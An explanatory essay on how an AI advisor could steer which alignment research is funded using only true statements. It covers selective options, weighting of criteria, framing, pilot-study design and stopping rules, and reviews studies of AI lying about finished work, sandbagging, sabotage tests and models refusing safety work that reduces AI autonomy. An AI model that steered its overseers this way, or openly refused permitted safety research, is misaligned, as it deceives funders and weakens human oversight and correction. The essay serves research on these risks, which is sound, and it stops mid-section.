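# AI influence over which alignment research directions get pursued

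## How alignment research directions are chosen and where AI advises

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Developers build a modern AI system by training a large neural network on data and feedback rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so the system can end up pursuing goals they did not intend. Such a system is called misaligned. Misalignment can be minor, as when a coding assistant rigs a program's tests instead of fixing the program. Many alignment researchers worry most about a highly capable system that works against the people who run it.

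Some misaligned systems might also hide what they are doing. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Other writers reserve the word for an AI that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. The paper's broader definition also covers an AI whose hidden objective concerns only which experiments its users run next.

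AI systems now do a good part of the work in AI research, and they can also advise on what that work should be. A research agenda is a set of related questions and methods that a person, group or funder commits to for months or years. Agenda advice is advice on which research to start, fund, continue or stop. Steering by advice means using agenda advice that contains no false statements to change which research gets done, in favour of goals the advised person does not share. The scope for such steering depends on how people choose agendas and how much of the choosing AI already does.

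### From a goal to a budget

A hypothetical foundation with ten million dollars to spend on deceptive AI first has to choose a goal, such as finding a reliable way to tell when a model is lying. Somebody then lists and ranks the options: look for traces of deception in the model's internal activity, build situations that tempt it to lie, or study which kinds of training make models honest. The foundation divides its money and computing power among them. Because AI experiments run on scarce and expensive chips, a share of a computing cluster can matter to a team as much as a salary. Each team picks a method, including which model to study and what result would count as success. Later, the foundation or the team decides whether to continue.

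Hardly anyone does all six steps alone, and the order isn't fixed. After a disappointing experiment, a team may return to the list of options or begin to doubt the goal.

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, similarly divides research at companies that build frontier models into six phases and more than sixty tasks. The first phase, "Decide", covers what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. Choosing a method falls mostly under the second, "Design". The other four are building, running, analysing and communicating.

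Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work; at 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request; at 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls the ratings subjective, and they measure how much of the work AI does. An AI that only suggested which of three projects to fund would probably score a 1 or a 2, even if the funder always followed its suggestion. A low rating on the "Decide" tasks would therefore be weak evidence that AI has little influence there.

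Inside a company, the right to choose research directions comes with seniority. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, employees there usually start by carrying out tasks that someone else specified. With more experience, they receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on.

### Why experts rank the options differently

Three examples show how much alignment agendas differ. Interpretability researchers study the inner workings of neural networks, hoping to learn what a model is computing and perhaps what goals it has. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways for people to supervise AI work that is too difficult for them to judge directly. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue about an answer, and the human judge only has to assess a single point that decides the dispute. Theorists try to work out mathematically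 how a trained system will behave in situations its training did not cover.

Each of these research directions could fail for different reasons. Bowkis and colleagues find two gaps in existing oversight methods. Breaking a hard question into smaller ones still leaves some that require judgement, and the methods have no good way to recombine answers whose uncertainties are correlated. The main alternative is to train an AI on tasks that people can mark and trust the skill to carry over to tasks they cannot. This requires understanding how skills carry over, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest that interpretability and learning theory could help. But measuring this directly would require marking the harder tasks, which people cannot do. A funder who accepts all of this still does not know how to split a budget between the two approaches.

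There is also disagreement about what the research is for. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, separate three ideals that all go by the name of alignment:

- *Task reliability*: the AI does what its developers and users want it to do.
- *Social judiciousness*: the AI, in the setting where people actually use it, does not create or worsen undesirable trends in society.
- *Takeover avoidance*: the AI does not optimise for undesirable effects in the real world. The fear behind this ideal is of future systems that are smarter than people and hide their objectives until nobody can interfere.

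Jha and colleagues argue that progress on one ideal can set back another. Someone worried about misinformation has reason to fund work that stops language models from confidently stating falsehoods, but someone worried about takeover may object to it. The same work can make a model more competent and more aware of its situation, and a misaligned model could use both to evade oversight. Similarly, a recommendation system that maximises clicks exactly as its developers wished succeeds at task reliability, but it fails at social judiciousness if it leaves its users addicted or polarised.

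One reply is that the ideals mostly agree in practice. Jha and colleagues accept that some projects, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serve several ideals at once, but they have found no published argument that this holds broadly. They use a conceptual argument to show that conflicts can arise, and leave open how often they do. They propose future experiments on questions such as the rate at which work against false statements also increases the abilities a scheming AI would need.

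Some of the disagreement is about facts. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, as Jha and colleagues point out, so researchers who give it low priority must find it implausible. This disagreement makes an AI's advice about research agendas hard to assess. If an AI tells a funder to put interpretability ahead of theory, the funder will find respected people on both sides and no settled ranking to compare the advice with.

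### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, which they take from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Success at a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, is verifiable, and experts reliably agree about it. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, have no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may differ.

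Bowkis and colleagues use the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for tasks that lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Not all fuzzy tasks are this difficult. People can tell at a glance whether a photograph contains a bus, even though it is hard to write down a rule for doing so. When judgement is systematically flawed, a funder can't fix the problem by adding reviewers and averaging their opinions, because averaging reduces independent, random mistakes but doesn't remove a bias that the reviewers share.

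Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. Physicists widely accepted it without good evidence until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. Physics recovered because its hypotheses are comparatively easy to test.

Bowkis and colleagues explain why alignment research is harder to evaluate than capabilities research, which aims to make AI more able. A capabilities team trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. An alignment team wants to know whether a powerful model will do something harmful once people rely on it, but can't safely test this directly. It relies on substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the network, or the behaviour of weaker models. How much a substitute reveals about the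 real question is itself a fuzzy judgement.

In a footnote, the paper names "steering a body of research" as another important hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, which involves dividing resources efficiently between directions and judging whether each is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. The main argument deals with two other tasks, measuring alignment and combining linked pieces of evidence, so the classification of steering is based more on the general case and the history of science than on any test of how well people steer. The classification is still plausible, because ranking agendas requires guessing what several lines of work would yield if funded, and the funder will see results only from the ones it picks.

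Bowkis and colleagues also set aside deliberate sabotage by a scheming AI. They argue that reviewers could miss serious errors even when no AI intends harm. Their work bears on how hard it is to check AI advice on research agendas, but leaves open whether an AI would exploit that difficulty.

Advice about a research agenda can include checkable claims, which a competent person can find true or false with the evidence available now. One example is the claim that a method failed on larger models in two published experiments. The claim that the method deserves a third of the budget can't be checked this way.

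### Early and late automation

The same paper sketches two stages in the automation of alignment research. Neither has a date attached.

In the early stage, AI agents work towards alignment measures, generate test environments and monitor other models for bad behaviour. People choose the measures and the high-level directions, and they assemble the evidence into an overall judgement of whether the next model is safe. The agents still make many small choices. An agent that probes a model for misconduct has to decide which kinds to look for, how to build the situation, how to interpret an ambiguous response and what to report. Bowkis and colleagues note that these choices feed into the larger judgements people make afterwards.

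In the late stage, the agents invent new research paradigms and new measures of success, propose directions within those paradigms, and increasingly write the safety assessments, perhaps with concepts that people find unfamiliar. People evaluate the output, steer the research at a high level, and decide on resources. Bowkis and colleagues compare the role of people at this stage to that of a funding body evaluating the results of a grant.

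In the late stage, people at the imaginary foundation still approve the spending. The AI now lists most of the options and chooses most of the methods, and it plays a large part in ranking the options because people decide based on what it shows them. Formal control over the budget would look much the same in both stages.

### How much of the work AI does now

The best public figures come from OpenAI, and they mostly describe AI carrying out tasks that people have chosen. The company's second report on the subject, *Research acceleration* (November 2026), estimates that its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that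 runs finished models. According to the news site Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers hand over.

*Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier OpenAI report from September, states that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by Epoch AI's phases and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This is the nearest thing to a direct measurement of agenda advice, but it is limited because it counts words, and a recommendation to drop a project takes one sentence while the project's code can run to many thousands of lines.

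OpenAI also asked its researchers where the central ideas behind its recent models had come from. Infobae reports that for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers in pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, credited people with every core idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, members of that group described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another came up with the main idea unaided, but it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people. The safety group's answer is the most relevant here because its work is closest to alignment research, but people's memories of where an idea began are not very reliable evidence.

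Some of the staff said that agents still lack research taste, the skill of judging which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. One researcher had no confidence that humans would keep their lead in ideas. Anthropic also reports large gaps in its model Claude's judgement in choosing goals, and calls taste a human advantage "for now". Even in its trial of agents that ran an alignment project from hypothesis to result, people had picked the problem.

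People can also change a research agenda quickly. The time OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, through hiring and transfers from other work. OpenAI says the growth picked up after its response to a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident and a management decision seem enough to explain the shift, without any AI advisor.

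Outside the companies, Estonia's research funding agency is comparing AI assessments of grant proposals with those human experts have already given, according to *Prorektor*, from the public broadcaster ERR. The agency has not yet decided whether to use AI in real funding rounds.

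## How advice can misdirect research without a false statement

A funder can check every fact in an AI's recommendation, find them all correct, and still fund the wrong research. People often mislead one another this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the example of someone who tells a colleague there is no board meeting on Thursday. The speaker believes this, but also believes there is one on Wednesday, and wants the colleague to conclude that there is none all week. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as actively using true statements to create a misleading impression. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) applies the term to language models and gives the example of praising a fund's historical returns while omitting its high risks.

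Steering by advice overlaps with paltering because neither involves a false statement. But advice counts as steering only if it shifts which research gets done, towards ends the advised person does not share.

Advice shifts a researcher's choice if they would have chosen differently with an equally capable advisor who shared their goals. Nobody can observe that alternative choice, so the definition doesn't provide a way to test for a shift. An advisor with different goals causes no shift if it recommends what one who shared the researcher's goals would have recommended.

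An advisor that says nothing false can still lead a listener to infer something false. It can also steer research without hiding its goals, just as a lobbyist can influence policy when everyone knows who pays them. Scheming is steering with hidden goals. The listener doesn't need to end up with a false belief either. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* describes deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, but the funder in the pilot-study example below believes nothing false and still funds what the advisor wants.

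### What steering by advice is not

An AI that reports a failed experiment as a success makes a false statement, and someone can catch it by rerunning the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, lied about having finished in 29% of samples. An AI can also spoil an experiment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model that it is being tested. They present this as an honest mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, but a scheming agent could do it on purpose. An AI can also sandbag, which means deliberately doing a task worse than it could. Spoiled experiments and sandbagging may well change the research agenda later, since funders drop projects that seem to fail, but that change results from bad work rather than advice.

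Flattery mostly has the opposite effect to steering, because an AI that tells a funder their plan is excellent leaves the research on its existing course. An AI that steers research sometimes has to argue against the funder's first preference.

An honest error doesn't serve a goal other than the funder's. An advisor can want exactly what the funder wants and still misjudge how to achieve it, even systematically. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that people often use "misalignment" for behaviours that differ in seriousness and purpose, starting with ordinary mistakes.

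Ordinary disagreement is the hardest to tell apart from steering, because experts often disagree about which projects are worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals. Before any discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed an estimated 53% of the time. After they talked in pairs, agreement rose to 68%, counting only preferences they held with strong confidence. Some had misread a proposal, while others disagreed about how well a technique would work. So an AI recommending a project that a respected expert would reject is, by itself, very weak evidence of steering. Even so, Baig and colleagues note that some proposals are much more important or tractable than others, and that a poor initial direction can waste substantial time.

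### Three hard cases

Suppose a foundation with ten million dollars for work on deceptive AI asks an advisor what it could fund. The advisor lists two projects and leaves out a third, on which kinds of training make models honest. It would be true to say "Here are two promising projects" but false to say "These are the only serious options." If the advisor says only the first, the omission counts as steering when the advisor left the project out for an end the foundation doesn't share and the foundation would otherwise have funded it. If the advisor left it out because it thought the project hopeless, that is a judgement, perhaps a bad one. Rogers and colleagues distinguish paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, from passively omitting relevant information. Steering by advice includes both, since either can change what the foundation funds.

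Suppose the advisor reports, correctly, that a method for reading a model's internal activity failed on larger models in two published experiments, but doesn't mention equally damaging facts it knows about a rival method. Every claim it makes is true and can be checked. Whether this is steering depends on why the advisor left those facts out and what the foundation asked for. If the foundation had asked for the strongest case against the first method, the advisor would be doing its job. A reader who has only the text often can't tell whether it is steering, because the same text could be good service in another conversation.

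An advisor might also be biased without having a hidden aim. For example, it might favour interpretability merely because its training data included a lot of enthusiastic writing about it. This kind of bias falls outside the definition, although it may shift the budget just as much. It should be easier to measure and correct, because an advisor with a hidden aim can adapt, for instance by pushing harder when a funder wavers or by giving balanced advice when it suspects a test.

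Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, provides evidence of leans of this kind. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after alignment training, the fine-tuning a developer uses to instil values such as safety and honesty. The trained model was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. Its ranking of the stakeholders in a business decision also shifted, but did not become neutral. A company that uses such a model takes on priorities that the model's developer chose and did not disclose. This can happen even if the model has no goals of its own. If a developer had set those priorities in order to influence its customers, the developer would be steering them through the model.

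### Options, criteria and emphasis

The simplest way for an AI advisor to steer research is to choose which options funders see. Funders can only compare the projects they have thought of, and an advisor is useful partly because it can suggest more. Park points out that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even when managers keep the formal right to sign off. A long list doesn't prevent steering, because the advisor could surround its favourite with five weak alternatives, each a real project that somebody has proposed.

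An advisor can also accept everyone's facts and change how much each criterion counts. Suppose the foundation scores two projects out of ten on how soon they will produce results and on how relevant they are to much more capable models. A set of situations that tempt models to lie gets 9 and 3, and a study of models' internal activity gets 4 and 7. With equal weights, the first project scores higher, by 6.0 to 5.5. If relevance gets 60% of the weight, the second scores higher, by 5.8 to 5.4. Both weightings are easy to defend, and neither is a factual claim.

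The choice of measure raises the same problem. Jha and colleagues urge researchers to distinguish alignment as a high-level ideal from the "alignment proxies" that experiments use. An advisor that suggests judging projects by their effect on a particular honesty test has already partly determined which project will rank highest.

There is direct evidence about the third means, which is to stress some true facts more than others. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave 12 model configurations the same six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, and asked for a short summary to help someone decide. In one version the instructions were neutral. In the other, the model worked for an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment. Nothing in the instructions told it to mislead anyone. Giannouris and colleagues compared the two summaries across 160 scenarios,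 looking at five things:

- *selection*: which facts the summary includes;
- *emphasis*: how much text each side gets;
- *ordering*: which facts come first;
- *specificity*: whether the numbers survive;
- *framing*: whether the wording plays up benefits or softens drawbacks, as when a cost of $8,900 becomes "just $8,900".

The models rarely dropped facts. Even the configuration whose selection of facts shifted most tilted its coverage by less than one fact in every ten summaries. Framing changed the most, shifting in the goal's favour in all 12 configurations. Facts that favoured the goal also came earlier. A funder who checked the summaries for missing information would therefore have found very little wrong. The researchers supplied the goal, so the experiment does not show that models have biases of their own. It also measured only the summaries, not what readers decided after reading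 them.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had participants discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue for it. Belief rose by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers also told the model to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.6 points. The effect was smaller partly because the model didn't argue for the theory at all in about 15% of these conversations. When it did argue for the theory, the effect was 64% as large as without the accuracy instruction. About 6% of the model's checkable claims were still false, so the experiment didn't test true statements alone. But belief rose by a similar amount, 5.1 points, in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate.

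Having to tell the truth clearly made it harder for the model to argue for conspiracy theories. But about nine in ten of these theories were false, so accurate information mostly counted against them, and in some conversations the model ended up arguing against the theory it was meant to support. Rival research agendas usually each have something real in their favour, so a truthful advisor would probably find it easier to argue for the agenda it preferred than to argue that governments control people with chemtrails.

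Putting other AI systems between the advisor and the funder may not help much. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that AI agents often accepted unsupported claims assembled from truthful fragments, even after a majority vote among several agents.

### Choosing the pilot study

An advisor can also influence what the funder learns by proposing the pilot study. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed that a persuader can gain by designing the investigation that informs another person's decision, even when that person is perfectly rational, sees the full result, and knows that the persuader designed the investigation to get a particular decision. In their main example, a prosecutor chooses which tests to run and must report everything to a judge who initially thinks the defendant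 is 30% likely to be guilty.

The same arithmetic applies to a research agenda. A funder thinks an agenda has a 30% chance of being sound and will back it only if that chance reaches 50%. The advisor is trying to get the agenda funded whether or not it is sound. The advisor proposes a pilot that always succeeds if the agenda is sound and has a 3/7 chance of succeeding if it is not, and tells the funder both probabilities.

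Out of 100 such agendas, 30 are sound and 70 are not. The pilot succeeds for all 30 sound ones and for 3/7 of the others, which is another 30. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an agenda is sound after a success:

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%

That is just enough for the funder to pay. The pilot succeeds 60% of the time, so the funder backs 60 out of 100 agendas, though only 30 are sound. Without a pilot, the funder would have backed none.

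The funder is right to believe that half of the agendas that pass are sound and that all of those that fail are unsound. Bayes' rule requires the funder's later estimates to average out at the original 30%, which they do, since 60% × 50% + 40% × 0% = 30%. Within that constraint, the advisor can arrange the estimates as it likes. It makes a failure lower the estimate to 0%, because the funder would have turned down those agendas anyway, and makes a pass raise it to exactly the 50% the funder requires. If unsound agendas passed more than 3/7 of the time, the estimate after a pass would fall below 50% and the funder would back nothing.

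A 50% threshold makes sense if a sound agenda gains as much as an unsound one loses. On those terms, the 30 good grants and the 30 bad ones cancel out, and the funder is exactly as well off as with no advice. The loss is the value of the better pilot that the funder could have run instead. Here is how some alternatives compare, per 100 agendas:

| Pilot | Funded | Sound | Unsound | Chance of being sound if funded |
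|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Advisor's pilot | 60 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Advisor's pilot, then a 70%-accurate check on each success | 30 | 21 | 9 | 70% |
| Funder's pilot, wrong 10% of the time in either direction | 34 | 27 | 7 | 79% |
| Perfect pilot | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% |

A pilot chosen by the funder does much better, even if it is imperfect. With 10% error rates, it misses three sound agendas but cuts the unsound grants from 30 to 7. A funder who can't replace the advisor's pilot can still add a check of their own. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that even a little extra information after a "guilty" result would help the judge, because that result leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting. An advisor that expected the check would design its pilot around it, so the third row of the table somewhat overstates the check's benefit.

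The advisor's gain also depends on the funder having a threshold. If the funder gave each agenda money in proportion to its chance of being sound, average spending would be the same whatever pilot the advisor picked. A selective study also isn't always the persuader's best option. In one of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist commissions a study for a politician who sets a policy on a continuous scale. The lobbyist generally does best by revealing everything or commissioning nothing, depending on how closely the lobbyist's preferred policy follows the policy best for society.

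Still, influence through experimental design seems to be common, and Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* calls it pervasive in economics and politics. In alignment research, an advisor could propose the model size, the data or the bar for success. A lie detector that only has to catch simple lies in a small model may pass whether or not the approach would work on a highly capable one. Disclosure also helps less than it does in theory, because nobody knows how often an unsound alignment agenda passes such a test. The funder in the example can calculate that a success means a 50% chance that the agenda is sound, but a real funder has to guess, and may not realise that the advisor has a preference.

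### Advising when to stop

An advisor can get the same result from fair experiments by controlling when they stop. Kamenica and Gentzkow credit Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo (2007) with analysing this kind of control over the flow of public information.

The same agenda, with a 30% chance of being sound, could be tested by experiments that each give the right answer 70% of the time. One success raises the estimate to exactly 50%, and one failure lowers it to about 16%. The advisor recommends more experiments until successes outnumber failures by one, then recommends funding. With no limit on experiments, a sound agenda is certain to reach that lead eventually, and an unsound one reaches it with probability 3/7. These probabilities are the same as in the advisor's pilot, so the funder again backs 60% of agendas.

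With at most three experiments, the funder backs 51%. If the funder had committed in advance to running all three and going with the majority, the figure would be 39%. The advisor says nothing false, because the evidence justifies funding whenever it recommends funding, and another experiment would be informative whenever it recommends one. The advisor could also work against an agenda that the funder already supports by suggesting a review right after a failure.

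### Delegating to an AI that may be misaligned

The funder in these examples knows, or could know, what the advisor wants. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) model someone who has to decide how far to rely on an AI without knowing whether it is aligned. In their medical example, a designer chooses which patient attributes, such as age or a pattern of symptoms, to reveal to the AI. The AI reports how those attributes relate to the need for treatment, and the designer treats every group in which, according to the report, at least half the patients need it. The designer scores 1 for treating someone who needs it, −1 for treating someone who doesn't, and 0 for leaving a patient untreated. An aligned AI reports the truth. A misaligned AI tries to make the designer's score as low as possible, but its report has to match the historical data, or the designer will catch it.

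Requiring an AI's report to match the data is only a weak constraint. Suppose the data show that 40% of patients need treatment, and the designer reveals an attribute that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%. The smaller group is exactly the patients who need treatment, but a misaligned AI reports that nobody in that group needs it and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report fits the data. The designer treats everyone in the larger group, none of whom need it, and scores −0.6, whereas an honest report would have led to a score of 0.4.

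This AI lies, so by the definition above it is reporting falsely rather than steering. But it lies only about things the data cannot contradict, and advice on research agendas is mostly about such things. A funder who checks an AI's account of past research learns little about its judgement of research that nobody has done.

The designer can limit how many patients the AI affects. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment, and the designer is willing to risk treating 10% of patients wrongly. The designer reveals only an attribute that singles out 10% of patients. A misaligned AI can get those patients treated for no reason, but it can't get the other 90% treated, because a report that they all need treatment would contradict the known 30% rate. The same limit means that an aligned AI can help only 10% of patients.

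When fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of patients need treatment, each unit of protection reduces the possible benefit by one unit. The designer should then trust the AI fully if the worst case gets less than half the weight, and ignore it if the worst case gets more than half. Fudenberg and Liang suggest interpreting this weight as the probability that the AI is misaligned.

Between a third and two-thirds, a misaligned AI has more options, because it can recommend treating either the group the attribute singles out or everyone else. Partial trust then becomes worthwhile. In the 40% example, full trust yields 0.4 at best and −0.6 at worst. If the designer reveals an attribute that singles out just under 20% of patients, the figures are close to 0.2 and −0.2. This policy gives up 0.2 of possible gain to avoid 0.4 of possible loss, and it is the best one when the worst case gets between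 a third and half of the weight.

The nearest equivalent for the foundation would be to let the AI's advice decide only part of the budget. If it decided how to spend one million of the ten million dollars, bad advice could directly waste only that million. The comparison is loose, though, because funders have no record of how many alignment agendas turn out to be sound. The medical designer has solid data on how many patients need treatment, which stops the AI from recommending treatment for nearly everyone. Fudenberg and Liang also assume a single decision and an AI that is either entirely aligned or entirely hostile, and they leave partial alignment and repeated advice for future work.

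Other theoretical work supports the basic trade-off. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a decision maker who has no reliable idea of which circumstances are likely, and so judges each rule by its worst case. Restricting the agent's discretion limits the harm but makes decisions less responsive to the situation. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that delegating every possible decision makes sense only with total trust, which means that if the person learns the agent expects some quantity to reach a given level, the person must come to expect the same. Delegating particular kinds of decision requires less trust, so a funder might reasonably let an AI choose sample sizes but not rank agendas.

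### The argument for concern

None of this shows that AI advisors do steer alignment research, or that it would matter much if they did. The argument for concern depends on five further premises, and it is considerably weaker if any of them is false. For example, people could discount an advisor's advice if they could easily detect its lean, and following the advice would do little harm if they could correct their mistakes quickly.

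1. *An AI advisor may have a lean that serves its own ends.* Some alignment research would make a misaligned AI's goals easier to discover or remove, so such an AI would have a reason to favour other research.
2. *The lean is hard to detect.* The checkable claims in the advice are true, and the rest consists of judgements on which honest experts disagree.
3. *Correction comes late.* An agenda can take years to show results, and the agendas that nobody funded show none. Bowkis and colleagues add that alignment research lacks safe feedback, because an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone notices the error.
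4. *Other advisors do not cancel it.* *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* proposes that developers consult a "parliament" of AI advisors, which they would train under slightly different conditions. Advisors with similar training may, however, lean the same way.
5. *People who keep the final decision still follow the advice.* They may lack the time or the knowledge to form a view of their own, or see no particular reason to overrule an advisor whose facts always check out.

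## Why an AI advisor might favour some directions

An AI advisor could favour some alignment agendas because it has a hidden goal to protect, or for reasons that involve no goal of its own, such as what its training rewarded. Either cause can produce the same recommendation, but only an advisor protecting a hidden goal has a reason to hide its bias.

### The hidden-goal motive

Suppose an AI has a goal that its developers did not intend and would remove if they found it. Interpretability research might let them read the goal from the network's internal activity, and research on how training shapes goals might let them keep it out of the next model. Other safety work, such as finding better ways to stop users from tricking a model into explaining how to make a weapon, reveals little about the model's own goals and leaves them unchanged. The AI therefore has a reason to steer people away from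 research that could expose or change its goal, and advising a funder gives it a way to do so.

The AI's gain from a piece of advice is roughly the fall in the chance that people discover or change its goal, multiplied by how much it would lose if they did. This gain is tiny for a single grant. If moving a million dollars out of interpretability cuts the chance of discovery from 10% to 9.9%, the AI gains a thousandth of what its goal is worth to it. The motive is stronger if the same model advises many funders, or if slanting the advice has almost no downside for the AI.

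### Objections to the motive

The AI may not know which agendas threaten it. Jha and colleagues describe conflicts between ideals that make this hard to judge. The same honesty training might stop an AI from lying or help it to hide, so an AI that argued against such a project could be arguing against its own interests. Current models are also weak at this kind of judgement, since Baig and colleagues found that they are worse than experienced researchers at comparing safety proposals. But a rough idea of the threats might be enough for an AI to favour some directions. Alignment researchers write openly about which methods they hope will catch a scheming AI, and some of that writing ends up in training data.

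Some models already treat safety research differently depending on its purpose. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models for the UK AI Security Institute in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research that they described as inappropriate or concerning, such as work that reduces a model's autonomy, and the refusals generally depended on the purpose of the research. Souly and colleagues chose purposes that seemed likely to provoke unusual behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how often models would refuse ordinary requests. The models also refused openly, which is the opposite of scheming. Still, they distinguished between safety projects, and their refusals made some projects harder to carry out with AI help.

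The argument also has a timing problem, because an agenda may take years to produce results, and by then the developer will probably have retired the model that gave the advice. An AI that only wanted to score well on its current task would have no reason to care about those results. To have a motive, it would need a goal that extends beyond its own period of use, such as wanting later models to share its values. An AI with such a goal might well get a chance to act on it, because in the research plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI helps work out how to align the next.

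It's also unclear whether separate copies of the AI would favour the same research directions. A developer runs many copies of a model at once, each in a different conversation. Bowkis and colleagues list shared weights (the numbers in the network that training sets) as one reason AI outputs may be more correlated than human ones. Copies with the same goal and similar information could all decide to play down interpretability without exchanging a message. However, a goal might appear only in certain contexts, or it might concern only the copy that has it, such as wanting its current conversation to continue. Copies might also make different mistakes about which research agendas threaten them, so that their influence partly cancels out.

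For current models, I find no objection as serious as the risk of exposure through their own reasoning.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it. Bowkis and colleagues note that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch because the models state their intentions in this reasoning or act in obviously deceptive ways. To steer a funder, an AI would have to work out which agenda threatens it, guess what the funder would accept and choose its facts accordingly, which today would probably leave traces. But Bowkis and colleagues doubt that present methods will keep working on models beyond human level, and outsiders can't always see the reasoning. For example, Souly and colleagues had the full reasoning of the Anthropic models they tested, but not that of GPT-5.

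Finally, a scheming AI may have quicker ways to undermine alignment research than giving slanted advice. If it runs experiments, it can sabotage them or do them badly, without waiting years for a funder's choices to matter. But a sabotaged experiment leaves code and data that someone can check, so it is easier to detect than a slanted ranking of research directions, which is a debatable judgement. Many AI advisors have no access to experiments, and those that do could use both methods. Slanted advice would therefore rarely be a scheming AI's whole plan, though it could be added to one with little effort.

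### Whether it has happened

There appears to be no documented case of an AI deliberately steering alignment research through its advice. The closest tests check whether models sabotage research tasks. Souly and colleagues gave four models chances to do poor work on projects to improve, change or monitor an AI, which in some scenarios was the model itself. The tasks included writing training data, choosing monitors and summarising experiments that compared versions of a model. An AI grader flagged some possible sabotage, but every flagged case that people reviewed was a false alarm. Souly and colleagues report no sabotage by any of the models.

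This is some evidence against the hidden-goal motive in those models, which date from 2025. It is weaker than it looks, because a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will notice. In 13% to 17% of cases, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 27% to 36%. None of the tasks involved advising on which research to fund. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) also reports that current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, though some have shown signs of covert underperformance.

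A case of steering would also be hard to document, because the text of the advice seldom shows why the AI favoured an agenda.

### Training on human approval

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this "optimisation pressure" pushes the AI towards research that looks correct to reviewers, so the errors that remain are mostly ones reviewers miss.

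For example, suppose an advisor in training recommends 100 research projects, of which 20 are bad, and reviewers notice 15 of the bad ones. Training then removes everything the reviewers marked down. That leaves 85 recommendations, 5 of them bad, so the error rate falls from 20% to about 6%. The advice is better on average, but reviewers who check it in the same way now catch none of the bad recommendations, when they used to catch three-quarters.

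People who rate an AI's advice on research agendas can't wait years to see which projects succeed, so they have to reward whatever seems convincing now. An advisor might learn to favour familiar methods, quick results or clean measurements, depending on what its raters liked. Developers often train a separate AI, called a reward model, to predict human ratings and then use it to score answers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents trained against the same reward model inherit its systematic biases, so several advisors could end up favouring the same directions.

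### What models read about AI

Training data can bias a model towards popular research topics, as in the earlier example of an advisor that favours interpretability. Stories and articles about AI systems in that data could also affect the model's advice, if it learns from them how an AI is supposed to behave.

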